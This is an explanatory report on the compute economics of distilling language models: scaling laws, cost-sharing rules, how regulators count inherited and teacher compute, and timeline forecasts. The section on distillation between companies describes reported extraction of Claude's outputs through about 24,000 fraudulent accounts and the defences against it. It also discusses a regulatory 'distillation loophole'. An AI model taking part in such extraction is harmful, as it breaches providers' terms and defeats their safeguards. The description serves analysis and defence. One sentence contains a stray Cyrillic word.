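Outsiders often can't get a closed model's probabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes how they instead collect the model's written answers, sometimes with the reasoning steps, and fine-tune the student on those. In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token, so the student gets feedback on its own mistakes.

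All three methods have the same three costs, which are training the teacher, running it and training the student. Running a model takes about two FLOP per weight per token, while training takes about six. So, roughly,

total = 6 × W_S × D_S + x × 2 × W_T × D_S + y × 6 × W_T × D_T

W_S and W_T are the numbers of weights in the student and teacher. D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens they train on. The factors x and y, between 0 and 1, set how much of the teacher's running and training costs to charge to this student.

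*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) treats the cost of training the student as small compared with the cost of running the teacher. By this formula, running the teacher costs more than training the student only if the teacher has over three times as many weights as the student.

### The distillation scaling law

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) give a slightly more exact form of the formula in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They wanted to predict how good a student would be before training it. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In separate experiments, they varied the students' size and data while keeping the teachers fixed, varied the teachers while keeping the students fixed, and varied both. They fitted one law to 697 distillation runs and an ordinary scaling law to 73 runs without a teacher.

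The distillation law is

student loss = T + (1 ÷ Tᵃ) × [1 + (T ÷ (d × L))ᵉ]⁻ᶠ × (A ÷ Wᵇ + B ÷ Dᶜ)ᵍ

T is the teacher's loss. The student has W weights and trains on D tokens, and L is the loss it would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The fitted constants are a = 2.55, b = 0.32, c = 0.64, d = 1.32, e = 11.1, f = 47, g = 0.76, A = 2,243 and B = 24,181.

The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The penalty shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more data, and it grows as the teacher gets better relative to the student. A better teacher helps at first, but eventually the penalty grows faster than the teacher's loss falls, and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues show how it can arise in a simplified mathematical model, where a strong teacher uses part of its limited capacity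 for patterns the student can't represent instead of patterns the student could have learned.

The teacher's size and training data affect the prediction only through its loss. The law fits the experiments to within about 1%.

### Who pays for the teacher?

Busbridge and colleagues compare distillation with ordinary training at equal total compute in four cases:

| Case | Running the teacher (x) | Training the teacher (y) | Better method |
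|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and its outputs are free | 0 | 0 | Distillation, up to a limit |
| Teacher exists but the developer must run it | 1 | 0 | Distillation, up to a limit |
| Developer trains a teacher and saves its outputs | 0 | 1 | Ordinary training |
| Developer trains and runs a teacher for one student | 1 | 1 | Ordinary training |

In the first two cases, the limit is an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. Distillation helps a student approach its best possible loss sooner, but that loss depends on the student's size, and ordinary training also reaches it with enough data. Near the limit, ordinary training takes less compute.

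In the last two cases, ordinary training works better than distillation except at very large budgets, where the two perform about equally. A developer making only one model would do better to spend the teacher's compute on that model.

The paper also reports that distilling a 500-million-weight student to a given loss takes about three quarters as much compute as ordinary training, and that distilling a 10-billion-weight student takes about half as much. It lists these savings under the fourth case, but that contradicts its main result, so they probably belong to a case that doesn't count the teacher's compute.

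The best teacher also depends on which costs the developer pays. If the developer pays only to run the teacher, it should be small and trained on far more data than usual, because small models are cheaper to run. The usual balance between size and data is best when the developer pays only for training.

The third case is meant for a developer with many students, but it counts the whole teacher against one of them. If N students share a teacher equally, y should be 1/N. Busbridge and colleagues allow fractional values in their formula but examine only 0 and 1, so they don't say how many students it takes to justify a teacher.

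### One student and ten students

Their fitted laws are enough to work out an example. Suppose a developer wants a model with 1 billion weights and could first train a teacher with 3 billion weights on 60 billion tokens. If the student then trains on 30 billion tokens of the teacher's probabilities, the law predicts a loss of 2.28. Ordinary training would need about 54 billion tokens to reach the same loss. The costs per student, in units of 10²⁰ FLOP, are:

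| Method | Training the student | Running the teacher | Training the teacher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | – | – | 3.2 |
| Distillation, one student | 1.8 | 1.8 | 10.8 | 14.4 |
| Ten students, teacher run for each | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Ten students, outputs saved | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Teacher and saved outputs already exist | 1.8 | – | – | 1.8 |

With one student, distillation costs 4.5 times as much as ordinary training. With ten, it costs slightly less if the developer runs the teacher once and saves the outputs. The break-even point is about nine students, but it could be anywhere from 5 to 20 if the predicted loss were off by 1%.

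Saving the teacher's outputs for 30 billion tokens would take about 1.9 petabytes, assuming a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and two bytes per probability. The developer could save only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, but Busbridge and colleagues found that this made students worse unless they also trained on the actual next token.

If the developer runs this teacher again for every student, distillation never saves compute, because running the teacher and training the student already take 3.6 units. By the same laws, a smaller teacher with 1.5 billion weights could reach the same loss after about 170 billion tokens. It would take 1.4 times as much compute to train but half as much to run, and distillation would save compute overall after about 30 students.

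### How much ability passes to the student?

The scaling law predicts loss on text like the training data, but the teacher's loss may be a poor guide to other abilities. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) distilled 24 teachers into a student with 1.7 billion weights. On text like the training data, a teacher's loss predicted the student's gain well, as in the scaling law. On 15 other tests, the best teacher was the same size as the student but had trained on six times as much data. It raised accuracy by 4.3% relative to ordinary training. A teacher with 8 billion weights and the same amount of data had a much lower loss but raised accuracy by only 2.8%.

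Even a teacher with less than half the student's parameters and fewer training tokens helped a little, but only when the distillation loss was mixed with the loss on real text, and the real text got most of the weight. Lu and Liu generally found pure distillation worse than a mixture, whereas Busbridge and colleagues found little difference and used pure distillation throughout. The scaling law from Busbridge and colleagues may therefore understate what a well-tuned mixture can do. However, Lu and Liu compare students after equal numbers of tokens and don't count the teacher's compute, so their gains aren't savings in total compute.

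*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 teacher-student pairs of Qwen2.5 models on mathematical reasoning. Only the teachers had gone through reinforcement learning. When teacher and student were the same size, the student came within half a percentage point of what reinforcement learning achieved directly. Increasing the teacher's size helped only until it roughly matched the student's. The smallest student, with 0.5 billion weights, reached 40.8% with a 3-billion-weight teacher but 37.7% with a 14-billion-weight one.

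Whenever the teacher was smaller than the student, the student ended up better than its teacher. A developer could therefore run reinforcement learning once on a small model and use that model to teach its larger ones. This would lower the cost of post-training, which can now exceed the cost of the base model. The larger models would lose some of the benefit, though, since the 14-billion-weight student reached 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with a teacher its own size.

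The type of teacher matters too. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a small student of a reasoning model scored 75.1 on writing summaries, while a small student of an equally large non-reasoning model scored 56.9. The second student did no better than the same model without distillation, so what its developer spent on running the teacher brought almost no benefit on this task.

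### A reasoning model for $14

Some of the cheapest reasoning models come from distillation. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost $14 at $2 per GPU-hour.

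The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 26.7% to 50%. The score reached 56.7% when the researchers extended the model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. This raises the cost of running the model but not of training it. Gemini scored 60%.

The $14 covers only the final training run. To choose the 1,000 examples, Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini answer about 59,000 questions, tested two Qwen models on the same questions, and used Anthropic's Claude to grade the answers. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples instead gave a score of only 36.7%. They also trained a model on all 59,000 examples, which took 394 GPU-hours, or about $790. It solved just one more AIME problem than the model trained on the selected 1,000.

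The largest omission is the base model. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 base, which is about the same size, took 1.12 million GPU-hours to train, or $2.2 million at the same hourly price. If Alibaba's costs were similar, s1 and its base model together cost about 160,000 times the headline figure. Adding research on the scale of Olmo 3's would bring the total to about $16 million, which still excludes any share of Gemini's cost.

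Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already given the model the ability to reason and that their examples only activated it. If they are right, 7 GPU-hours is a fair estimate of m for someone who has a suitable base model and access to a strong teacher, but it is almost no use for estimating the cost of producing a reasoning model without that base and teacher.

The method also fails often enough that a developer should budget for several attempts. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared students on five mathematics tests before and after training on a teacher's written reasoning. In most setups, the students scored lower after the training.

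### Model families

A company that sells models in several sizes can use the largest as a teacher for the smaller ones. It needs that model for customers anyway, so it can reasonably treat the training cost as already paid. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini, Apple's AFM and Nvidia's Minitron among the model families in which distillation produced better models than ordinary pretraining. They also cite one study that found the opposite.

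Minitron combines distillation with pruning, which removes the parts of a trained network that contribute least. The smaller network then trains on the original's outputs to recover some of the lost performance. Since it starts with some of the original's weights, it reuses part of the pretraining directly.

Distillation can save only part of a model family's pretraining compute because the largest model takes most of it. Suppose a company plans models with 15, 8 and 4 billion weights and would otherwise train each on the same number of tokens. The largest would account for 15/27, or 56%, of the total compute. Even if the other two needed no compute, the company would save only 44%.

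Smaller students also lose some of the teacher's ability. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with students that DeepSeek made from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, while the students scored 72.6% with 32 billion weights, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. On MATH, an easier test, the smallest student scored 83.9% and R1 scored 97.3%. A developer who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much ability the smallest student had kept.

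Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce compute severalfold across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin. Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models do nearly as well as the full versions on many tests, but worse on some that require a lot of factual knowledge.

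### Distillation between companies

A company can also distil a competitor's model, in which case the competitor has paid for the teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

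Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, 100 billion would cost $1 million, less than 1% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the year to September 2025. The price of access normally covers the cost of running the model and contributes something to its development. But a customer who uses the answers to train a competing model pays no more for them than anyone else. Distillers may pay less. A 2026 advisory from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes teams of developers sharing subscriptions bought in bulk.

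Anthropic argues that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the model being distilled and supports limits on chip exports to China. The American agencies also report lower spending and shorter development times. Neither claim shows how much of the research distillation replaces. Epoch AI points out that developing reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning in addition to distillation, so a distiller still has to build practice tasks and run that training itself.

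MiniMax's accounts are inconclusive. Denain and Wu note that the company's relatively high share of spending on final training runs is consistent with distillation. But much of that share went to the video generator Hailuo, and conversations with Claude about coding are unlikely to have replaced much of the research behind Hailuo.

The owner of a teacher can make distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. A 90% cut would reduce 100 billion tokens to 10 billion, still more than the estimate for distilling R1, while a 99% cut would leave 1 billion. The owner can also keep its strongest model private or limit it to selected customers, so competitors must wait for a comparable teacher or pay to develop the same abilities themselves.

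## Rules for dividing a shared cost

When a developer trains on a competitor's outputs, builds on its base model or copies its recipe, part of the competitor's spending contributes to the new model. The accounting rule determines how much of that spending counts toward the new model's cost. Two reasonable rules can produce costs for the same model that differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

### Four charges for one model

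Suppose developers use 900 units of compute on research and 90 on pretraining one base model, then derive ten models from it at 1 unit each, where a unit is 10²⁴ FLOP. Research accounts for 90% of the 1,000-unit total, close to Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI's spending in 2024.

| Rule | Calculation | Charge to one model | Charges for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 900 + 90 + 1 | 991 | 9,910 |
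| Research left to the field | 90 + 1 | 91 | 910 |
| Equal shares | (900 + 90) ÷ 10 + 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Marginal cost | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The full-history charge of 991 is correct for any one of the models, since none could exist without the research and the base. But the ten charges add up to 9,910, almost ten times what the developers spent, because each includes the same research and base. Someone who estimated the industry's chip needs by adding up such figures would conclude that it needs about ten times as many chips as it has.

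Assigning research to the field as a whole, instead of to individual models, removes the largest item but still counts the base model ten times, once for each derived model. The charges total 910, while the base and the ten derived models together took 100.

If the base is free to use, the next developer has to pay the marginal charge of 1. Together, the marginal charges leave 990 of the 1,000 units unassigned, so a company that priced its models this way would recover 1% of its costs.

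Only equal shares add up to the true total, but the equal share of 100 doesn't match what any model added to spending. The developers had spent 991 by the time they finished the first model, and each later one added 1.

### Runways and orders of arrival

Equal shares are harder to defend when the models don't all use the same things. Suppose that only six of the ten use the shared base, and four developers pretrain their own models instead, at 90 units each for all their training. The total is now

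900 + 90 + 6 × 1 + 4 × 90 = 1,356

An equal split would assign 135.6 to every model, so each share for the six models with a common base would include part of the cost of four pretraining runs that were not used to make them.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a general solution in 1951. In his solution, the users arrive one at a time, and each pays whatever its arrival adds to the total cost. Early arrivals pay more, so each user's payment depends on the order. A user's Shapley value is its average payment over all possible orders.

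In the original example, the first model to arrive pays 991 and the other nine pay 1 each. Every model comes first in a tenth of the orders, so its Shapley value is

(1/10) × 991 + (9/10) × 1 = 100

which is the same as an equal share.

The Shapley value splits the cost of each component equally among the models that need it. If k models need a component, the first of them to arrive is charged its full cost and the others are charged nothing. Each of the k models is equally likely to be first, so its average charge is 1/k of the component's cost. The Shapley value can therefore be calculated without going through every order of arrival, of which there are more than 3.6 million for ten models.

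Littlechild and Owen worked out this rule for airport runways in 1973. A small plane needs only a short runway, while a large one needs the same runway plus an extension. Suppose the short runway costs 60, the extension costs 40, and small planes make eight landings while large planes make two. All ten landings split the 60 equally, and the two large-plane landings split the 40. A small plane therefore pays 6 per landing and a large one pays 26, so the ten landings together cover the full 100.

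A runway is a single line, whereas a family of models branches. It is more like an irrigation ditch, where each farmer helps pay for the stretches between the source and their own field. The same rule works there. For the ten models it gives

- with the shared base: 900/10 + 90/6 + 1 = 106
- with separate pretraining: 900/10 + 90 = 180

and 6 × 106 + 4 × 180 = 1,356, the amount spent.

The rule also rewards sharing. If one of the four independent developers had used the common base instead, its charge would have been about 104 instead of 180, and the six developers already using the base would each have been charged about 104 instead of 106. These reductions total 89, exactly the amount the field would have saved.

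Shapley's method is the only one that meets these four conditions: the charges add up to the total cost, users that add the same costs pay the same, a user that adds no cost pays nothing, and dividing two bills separately gives the same result as dividing them together.

Those conditions sound fair, but they leave out benefits. A model that earns billions of dollars is charged the same share of the research as a hobbyist's experiment. The method also assumes that the hobbyist would have paid for all of the research and the base if nobody else had, which is plainly false. Because every model counts as one user, a company can lower the charge per model by releasing trivial variants. Adding 90 variants that take almost no compute to make lowers the charge to each of the original ten models from 100 to about 11, although it saves no compute.

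### Counting users who don't exist yet

A developer can find the marginal cost in its own records. A rule that assigns research costs to the field as a whole also requires the cost of the base model, which its owner may not have published. A full-history charge requires the cost of the research too, which few developers have disclosed.

Equal shares and the Shapley value require all of this plus the number of users, some of which don't exist yet. The first derived model's share is 991 when it appears. A second model reduces each share to 496, and with ten models each share is 100. A developer can revise the shares as models are added or guess the final number of users at the start.

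If a developer wrongly predicts how many models will share a base, the charges won't add up to what it spent. A developer that expected 100 models would charge each one 10.9 units. If only ten appeared, their charges would total 109, leaving 891 of the 1,000 units spent unassigned. If it had expected five, it would have charged each model 199, and the ten together would have been charged 1,990, nearly twice what was spent. The number of models is hard to predict because it depends on how long the base stays useful, which depends on when somebody releases a better one.

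### Publishing the parts

Researchers can avoid guessing the number of users by publishing the shared and separate costs, so that readers can supply their own number. *Mixture of Training* (Sabry, Augenstein and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a method of pretraining a language model in pieces.

Researchers cut a 12-layer model with 1.3 billion weights into two halves and trained each half separately. Half a network can't predict text by itself, so they placed each half inside part of a smaller pretrained model, which they called an aligner, and kept the aligner's weights fixed. They then joined the two halves, discarded the aligner's layers and trained the whole model for a while. The resulting model predicted text as well as one trained in the ordinary way.

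The ordinary run took 268.4 EFLOPs (units of 10¹⁸ FLOP). The new method took 255.3, plus 29.7 for the aligner. Charged in full to one model, that makes 285.0, so the new method costs more. But other models of the same width could use the same aligner. If k training runs share it, each costs

255.3 + 29.7/k

Compute per run is 270.2 EFLOPs when two runs share the aligner and 265.2 when three do, so the method saves compute only with three or more runs. The saving can't exceed 13.1 EFLOPs per run, or about 5%, however many runs share the aligner.

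Sabry and colleagues also count only independent training runs as users. Checkpoints and test runs from one project don't add to k, which prevents trivial variants from inflating it. They haven't yet shown that a second independent model can use the aligner, so k is still 1 in practice. They present the result as evidence that sharing can work in principle and don't claim a general saving.

The "fully charged" figure counts only one of the five aligners that Sabry and colleagues trained, which differed in size and length of training. That one used the least compute, 29.7 EFLOPs, and worked about as well as the others. The other four took 363.1 EFLOPs, more than the whole 285.0. Counting all five would raise the break-even point from three runs to 30, and that still leaves out the other test runs.

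### Inherited weights

Researchers use Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 AI models to study trends in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a model's training compute includes the compute used to train any pretrained base it builds on. In the ten-model example, every derived model would have an entry of 91. These entries are useful for comparing a model's compute with its abilities, but adding them up counts popular bases many times.

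The database has a separate column for fine-tuning compute, which would show the marginal cost. But according to Epoch AI's published list of fields, only 260 models have a fine-tuning figure, while 709 have a recorded base model. For at least 449 of those 709, a reader who wants the marginal cost has to subtract the base model's compute from the total, if the base model's compute is known.

The compute column includes the training of any previously published base model the developer started from, but the neighbouring training time column leaves it out. Dividing compute by training time for a model built on such a base would therefore make the developer's chips look much faster than they were.

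The choice of rule can change a model's estimated cost more than errors in the estimates do. Epoch AI labels an estimate "likely" when it expects the true value to lie within a factor of ten. Including the cost of the V3 base model multiplies the cost of DeepSeek-R1 by about 20, which is more than that margin.

Lawmakers face the same choice, because several laws apply only to models above a training-compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10 units in the example. California and New York set the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ FLOP, or 100 units. A derived model exceeds both thresholds at its full-history charge of 991 units. It exceeds only the European one at 91 units, and neither at its marginal cost of 1 unit.

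The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count the compute used to produce inherited weights, whether they start from an existing model or merge several. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The guidelines also avoid some double counting by treating everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, so a company that made all ten derived models would have one model to account for.

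A різne rule applies to outsiders who modify somebody else's model, since making every hobbyist responsible for a base that cost millions would be harsh. The Commission treats the outsider as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. If the base took 90 units, the threshold is 30, and a developer that adds 1 is far below it. Cursor's additional training for Composer 2.5 took more than five times as much compute as the base, so it would be well above the threshold. The Commission says that few modifications currently exceed the threshold, and that it wrote the test with the future in mind.

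If the outsider doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 units for a model with systemic risk. In the example, a developer that added 10 units would become a provider if the base model's compute were secret, but not if it were public, for the same training. An outsider that becomes a provider has to document only its own modification, even though a comparison with the base model determines whether it becomes one.

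California's law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. New York copied this wording in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that post-training can therefore push a model over the threshold. If the developer of the 90-unit base added 11 units of reinforcement learning, the total would be 101, and the result would be a frontier model.

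Both laws are less clear about an outsider that adds the same 11 units. In total, 101 units of compute went into its model, but the laws define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much compute, and the outsider has used only 11. The model might be a frontier model even though its maker isn't a frontier developer. Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

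California earlier considered a separate threshold for such cases. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to a California State Assembly document. A threshold like this has the advantage that the developer needs to measure only its own training.

None of these laws uses equal shares, which would be impractical. A company has to know before training whether a law will apply, and its equal share would depend on models that other people might make later. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can check, and equal shares would allow neither.

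### The teacher's compute

A distilled model inherits no weights from its teacher, so a rule that traces weights leaves out the teacher. The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also counted a smaller model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the smaller model's own training cost more than $5 million. The law passed on the teacher's legal status but did not add the teacher's compute to the student's.

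At the $2.2 million per 10²⁴ FLOP used earlier for the Chinese companies, $5 million buys about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The law would therefore not have covered a student model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or a far cheaper model like s1. The governor signed this version in December 2025, but in March 2026 the state replaced it with wording close to California's, which doesn't mention distillation.

The Commission seems to have changed its position too. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, support the Commission's draft because the draft counted teacher models. Under the final guidelines, developers need not count the training of a teacher model used in distillation. They must count the compute used to generate synthetic training data unless the data are public, so in many cases they must count running the teacher but not training it.

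A company could train a very large model privately, distil it into a smaller one and report only the smaller one's compute. Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole, and they criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending rules that allow it. They propose counting all the compute that a developer uses upstream of the final system, including the compute used to train a teacher model.

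Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose well-known $6 million cost excludes the R1 model that helped to train it. They say that including R1 would make the project look far more expensive, but DeepSeek's later figures suggest it would raise V3's cost by only about 5%, if V3's teacher cost about as much on top of its base as the whole R1 project did. Leaving out research probably lowers the figure much more. Leaving out the teacher matters more when it is much larger than the student, as in most model families.

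Casper and colleagues make an exception for resources that anyone can get free, because records of how people made them are often poor and everyone has access to them anyway. A developer that added 1 unit to someone else's open base of 90 would report 1, whereas the total under California's wording would be 91. A company could exploit the exception by releasing its own base and then building on it, so Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months.

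One informal online proposal for international limits on training goes much further. It would count all the computation in a model's causal history back to before September 2021, including the computation that went into base models, into models that generated some of the training data, and into any earlier models that those were built from or trained on.

Adding up the computation behind a model's ancestors can count the same work twice when their histories overlap. Suppose that one of the ten derived models trained on data generated by another. Each has a history of 91 units, for a sum of 182, but both histories include the same base. Counting each computation once gives 92, plus whatever computation was used to generate the data. If several generations of models train on one another's outputs, a simple sum could count the same pretraining run many times in one model's total.

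### Failed experiments

Epoch AI's database counts only pretraining and fine-tuning as training compute, so the figure excludes failed experiments. In the ten-model example, this leaves out nearly all of the 900 units of research. Similarly, one of the database's two measures of how fully a developer used its chips excludes calculations that didn't affect the finished model.

The European Commission addresses most directly which compute developers must count. They may leave out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research or failed experiments with synthetic data. But if a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it has to count all 100, because it needed them to find those ten. If it rejects the whole batch and abandons the idea, it counts none. Under these rules, the Olmo 3 team could probably leave out most of its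 development compute.

SB 53 and New York's amended law don't mention failed experiments. They refer to the compute used to train the model, and the activities they list all change its weights, so the natural reading leaves experiments out. The first version of New York's law excluded experiments more explicitly. It covered large models only if their compute cost more than $100 million, and it defined that cost as the price of the final training run.

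Casper and colleagues object to rules that leave out discarded branches of a project, because a company could then label much of its development as discarded. They are less sure whether to count basic research that a company later uses in a model, and accept that some ambiguity is inevitable because a company's projects are never completely separate. They propose that developers submit an itemised account that regulators could audit. An audit could catch false entries, but it wouldn't settle how to divide the cost of an experiment that helped five models.

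There are also good reasons to exclude research compute from a legal threshold. Counting all 900 units toward each of the ten derived models would put every one far above 10²⁶ FLOP, including any that were small and harmless. A developer that tested its ideas carefully would also face stricter rules than one that guessed well and trained the same model.

Even the online proposal to count a model's whole causal history would miss most failed experiments. Read literally, that history includes every experiment that led a researcher to choose one setting over another, but the proposal exempts any training run that starts from random weights and uses only data from before September 2021. A company could spend years perfecting a recipe, use it to train a new model on text from before that date, and report only the last run.

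The proposal instead accounts for research by lowering its limits when somebody discovers how to train models more efficiently. The AI Act similarly lets the Commission adjust its thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. A regulator that does this has to estimate how much a discovery reduces the compute needed for a given ability, but doesn't have to find out what the discovery cost or divide that cost among the models that use it.

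## What timeline models charge, and how far it moves the date

Much like a regulator adjusting a threshold, most timeline models built since Cotra's estimate how far research lowers the compute needed for a given ability and leave the cost of the research out of the requirement. Some also track the inputs to research, so a forecaster can see how the date changes when a company runs more or fewer experiments.

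These models use effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. If developers now need only a third as much compute to reach some ability, each FLOP counts as three. A forecaster can then hold the requirement fixed and count better methods as an increase in the effective size of the largest run, whereas Cotra lowered the requirement. Both approaches give the same date, but combining them counts the same research twice. Suppose the requirement is 10³⁰ FLOP, the largest run is 10²⁷, and methods become ten times more efficient. The gap shrinks from three orders of magnitude to two. Applying both adjustments would wrongly shrink it to one.

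### Where the models put research

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, gives the formula for the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives research its own formula, a production function that combines capital, labour and effective compute into software research, which raises software efficiency. By default, each doubling of research input produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so ten times as much research makes software about 18 times as efficient. A company pays for both the research and the largest run, but only the run has to meet the requirement.

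Davidson's median requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of the early 2020s, which lies between Cotra's medium-horizon and long-horizon estimates. It may therefore include some of evolution's work, as Cotra's did. Davidson also allowed the final result to be many AI systems working together, but the requirement applies to one training run. If a group of specialised models shared a base, the largest run would probably be the base's pretraining, and Davidson's model would not include the specialists' additional training.

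Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates an economy in which a planner decides how much to invest in chips, research and other capital. The size of the largest training run, C_T, grows each year by the effective compute the planner allocates to training. The share of tasks that AI can do rises with C_T and reaches 100% at a requirement called T, though extra compute when the model is used can make up for some training. In the paper's example, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP matches one trained with 10³¹ if it can use up to a hundred times as much compute on a hard task. This replaces some of the one-time training compute with extra compute for each use.

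GATE measures research in dollars:

growth rate of software efficiency = θ × Iᵏ ÷ Sᶠ

I is the money invested in software research, S is the efficiency already reached, and the other letters are constants. When f is positive, progress gets harder as efficiency rises. The planner divides the available chips between training and inference only, so more research never takes chips from the largest run. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, objected that it doesn't discuss the share of compute used for experiments, which Greenblatt thought was larger than the share used for either training or useful inference. The developers' accounts support the comparison with training. If GATE gives the largest run chips that a real company would need for experiments, its dates are too early.

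The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, does track experiment compute. Its model divides a company's compute among training, experiments and AI coders in fixed proportions. The largest run is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and research works as follows:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ Sᵇ

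The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) bases experiment throughput on both compute and coding labour, neither of which can fully replace the other. By default, it raises experiment compute to the power 0.65, so ten times as much compute raises throughput by a factor of 4.5 at most. In most of its simulations, better software accounts for the majority of progress toward human-level AI. Experiments can therefore affect the date more than the size of the largest training run does, although the requirement doesn't include their compute.

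The group now bases its requirement on measurements of AI models instead of on the brain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tests how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The group first extrapolated these results to the point where AI could take over all of a company's coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added measures of how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue it earns. All these measurements come from finished models, which already benefit from earlier research, inherited weights and distillation. Adding evolution's search to such a requirement would count something the models' developers have evidently managed without.

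| Model | Largest training run | Research input | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Affordable FLOP for one run | None; efficiency improves on a schedule | Brains and evolution |
| Davidson, 2023 | Software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars | Capital, labour and compute | Brains and evolution |
| GATE, 2025 | All effective compute allocated to training so far | Dollars | Chosen by the user |
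| AI Futures, 2025 | Training compute × software efficiency | Experiment compute, coding labour and taste | Measured performance of AI |

### From a factor to a delay

How much these choices matter depends on how quickly effective compute is growing. Let E be the effective compute of today's largest run, g the factor by which it grows each year, and Q the requirement. After t years the largest run has E × gᵗ, so it meets the requirement when

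t = log(Q ÷ E) ÷ log g

If a forecaster multiplies the requirement by k, for instance by adding research to it, the new date is log(kQ ÷ E) ÷ log g. Subtracting the old date leaves

delay = log k ÷ log g

If growth is the same, a tenfold increase in the compute requirement causes the same delay whether the original requirement was 10²⁸ FLOP or 10³⁸ FLOP.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a 2025 review in which John Crox compared the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson had assumed with what Epoch AI later measured. Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth a year, and Epoch AI measured 10.7-fold. On a log scale, about three quarters of the difference came from algorithms, which improved threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold. The table applies both rates to several possible charges.

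| What the forecaster adds | Factor k | Delay at 3.6-fold growth | Delay at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, at the median ratio estimated in 2024 | 2.2 | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
| Research, at Olmo 3's ratio | 5.6 | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |
| Research, at about OpenAI's 2024 ratio | 10 | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| Evolution's search, added to one unadjusted lifetime | 10¹⁷ | 31 years | 17 years |

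The research ratios come from dollars or GPU-hours, so the factors would be somewhat smaller in FLOP and the delays shorter. Even without that correction, counting research toward the model's compute moves the date by less than two years, whereas counting evolution's search moves it by decades.

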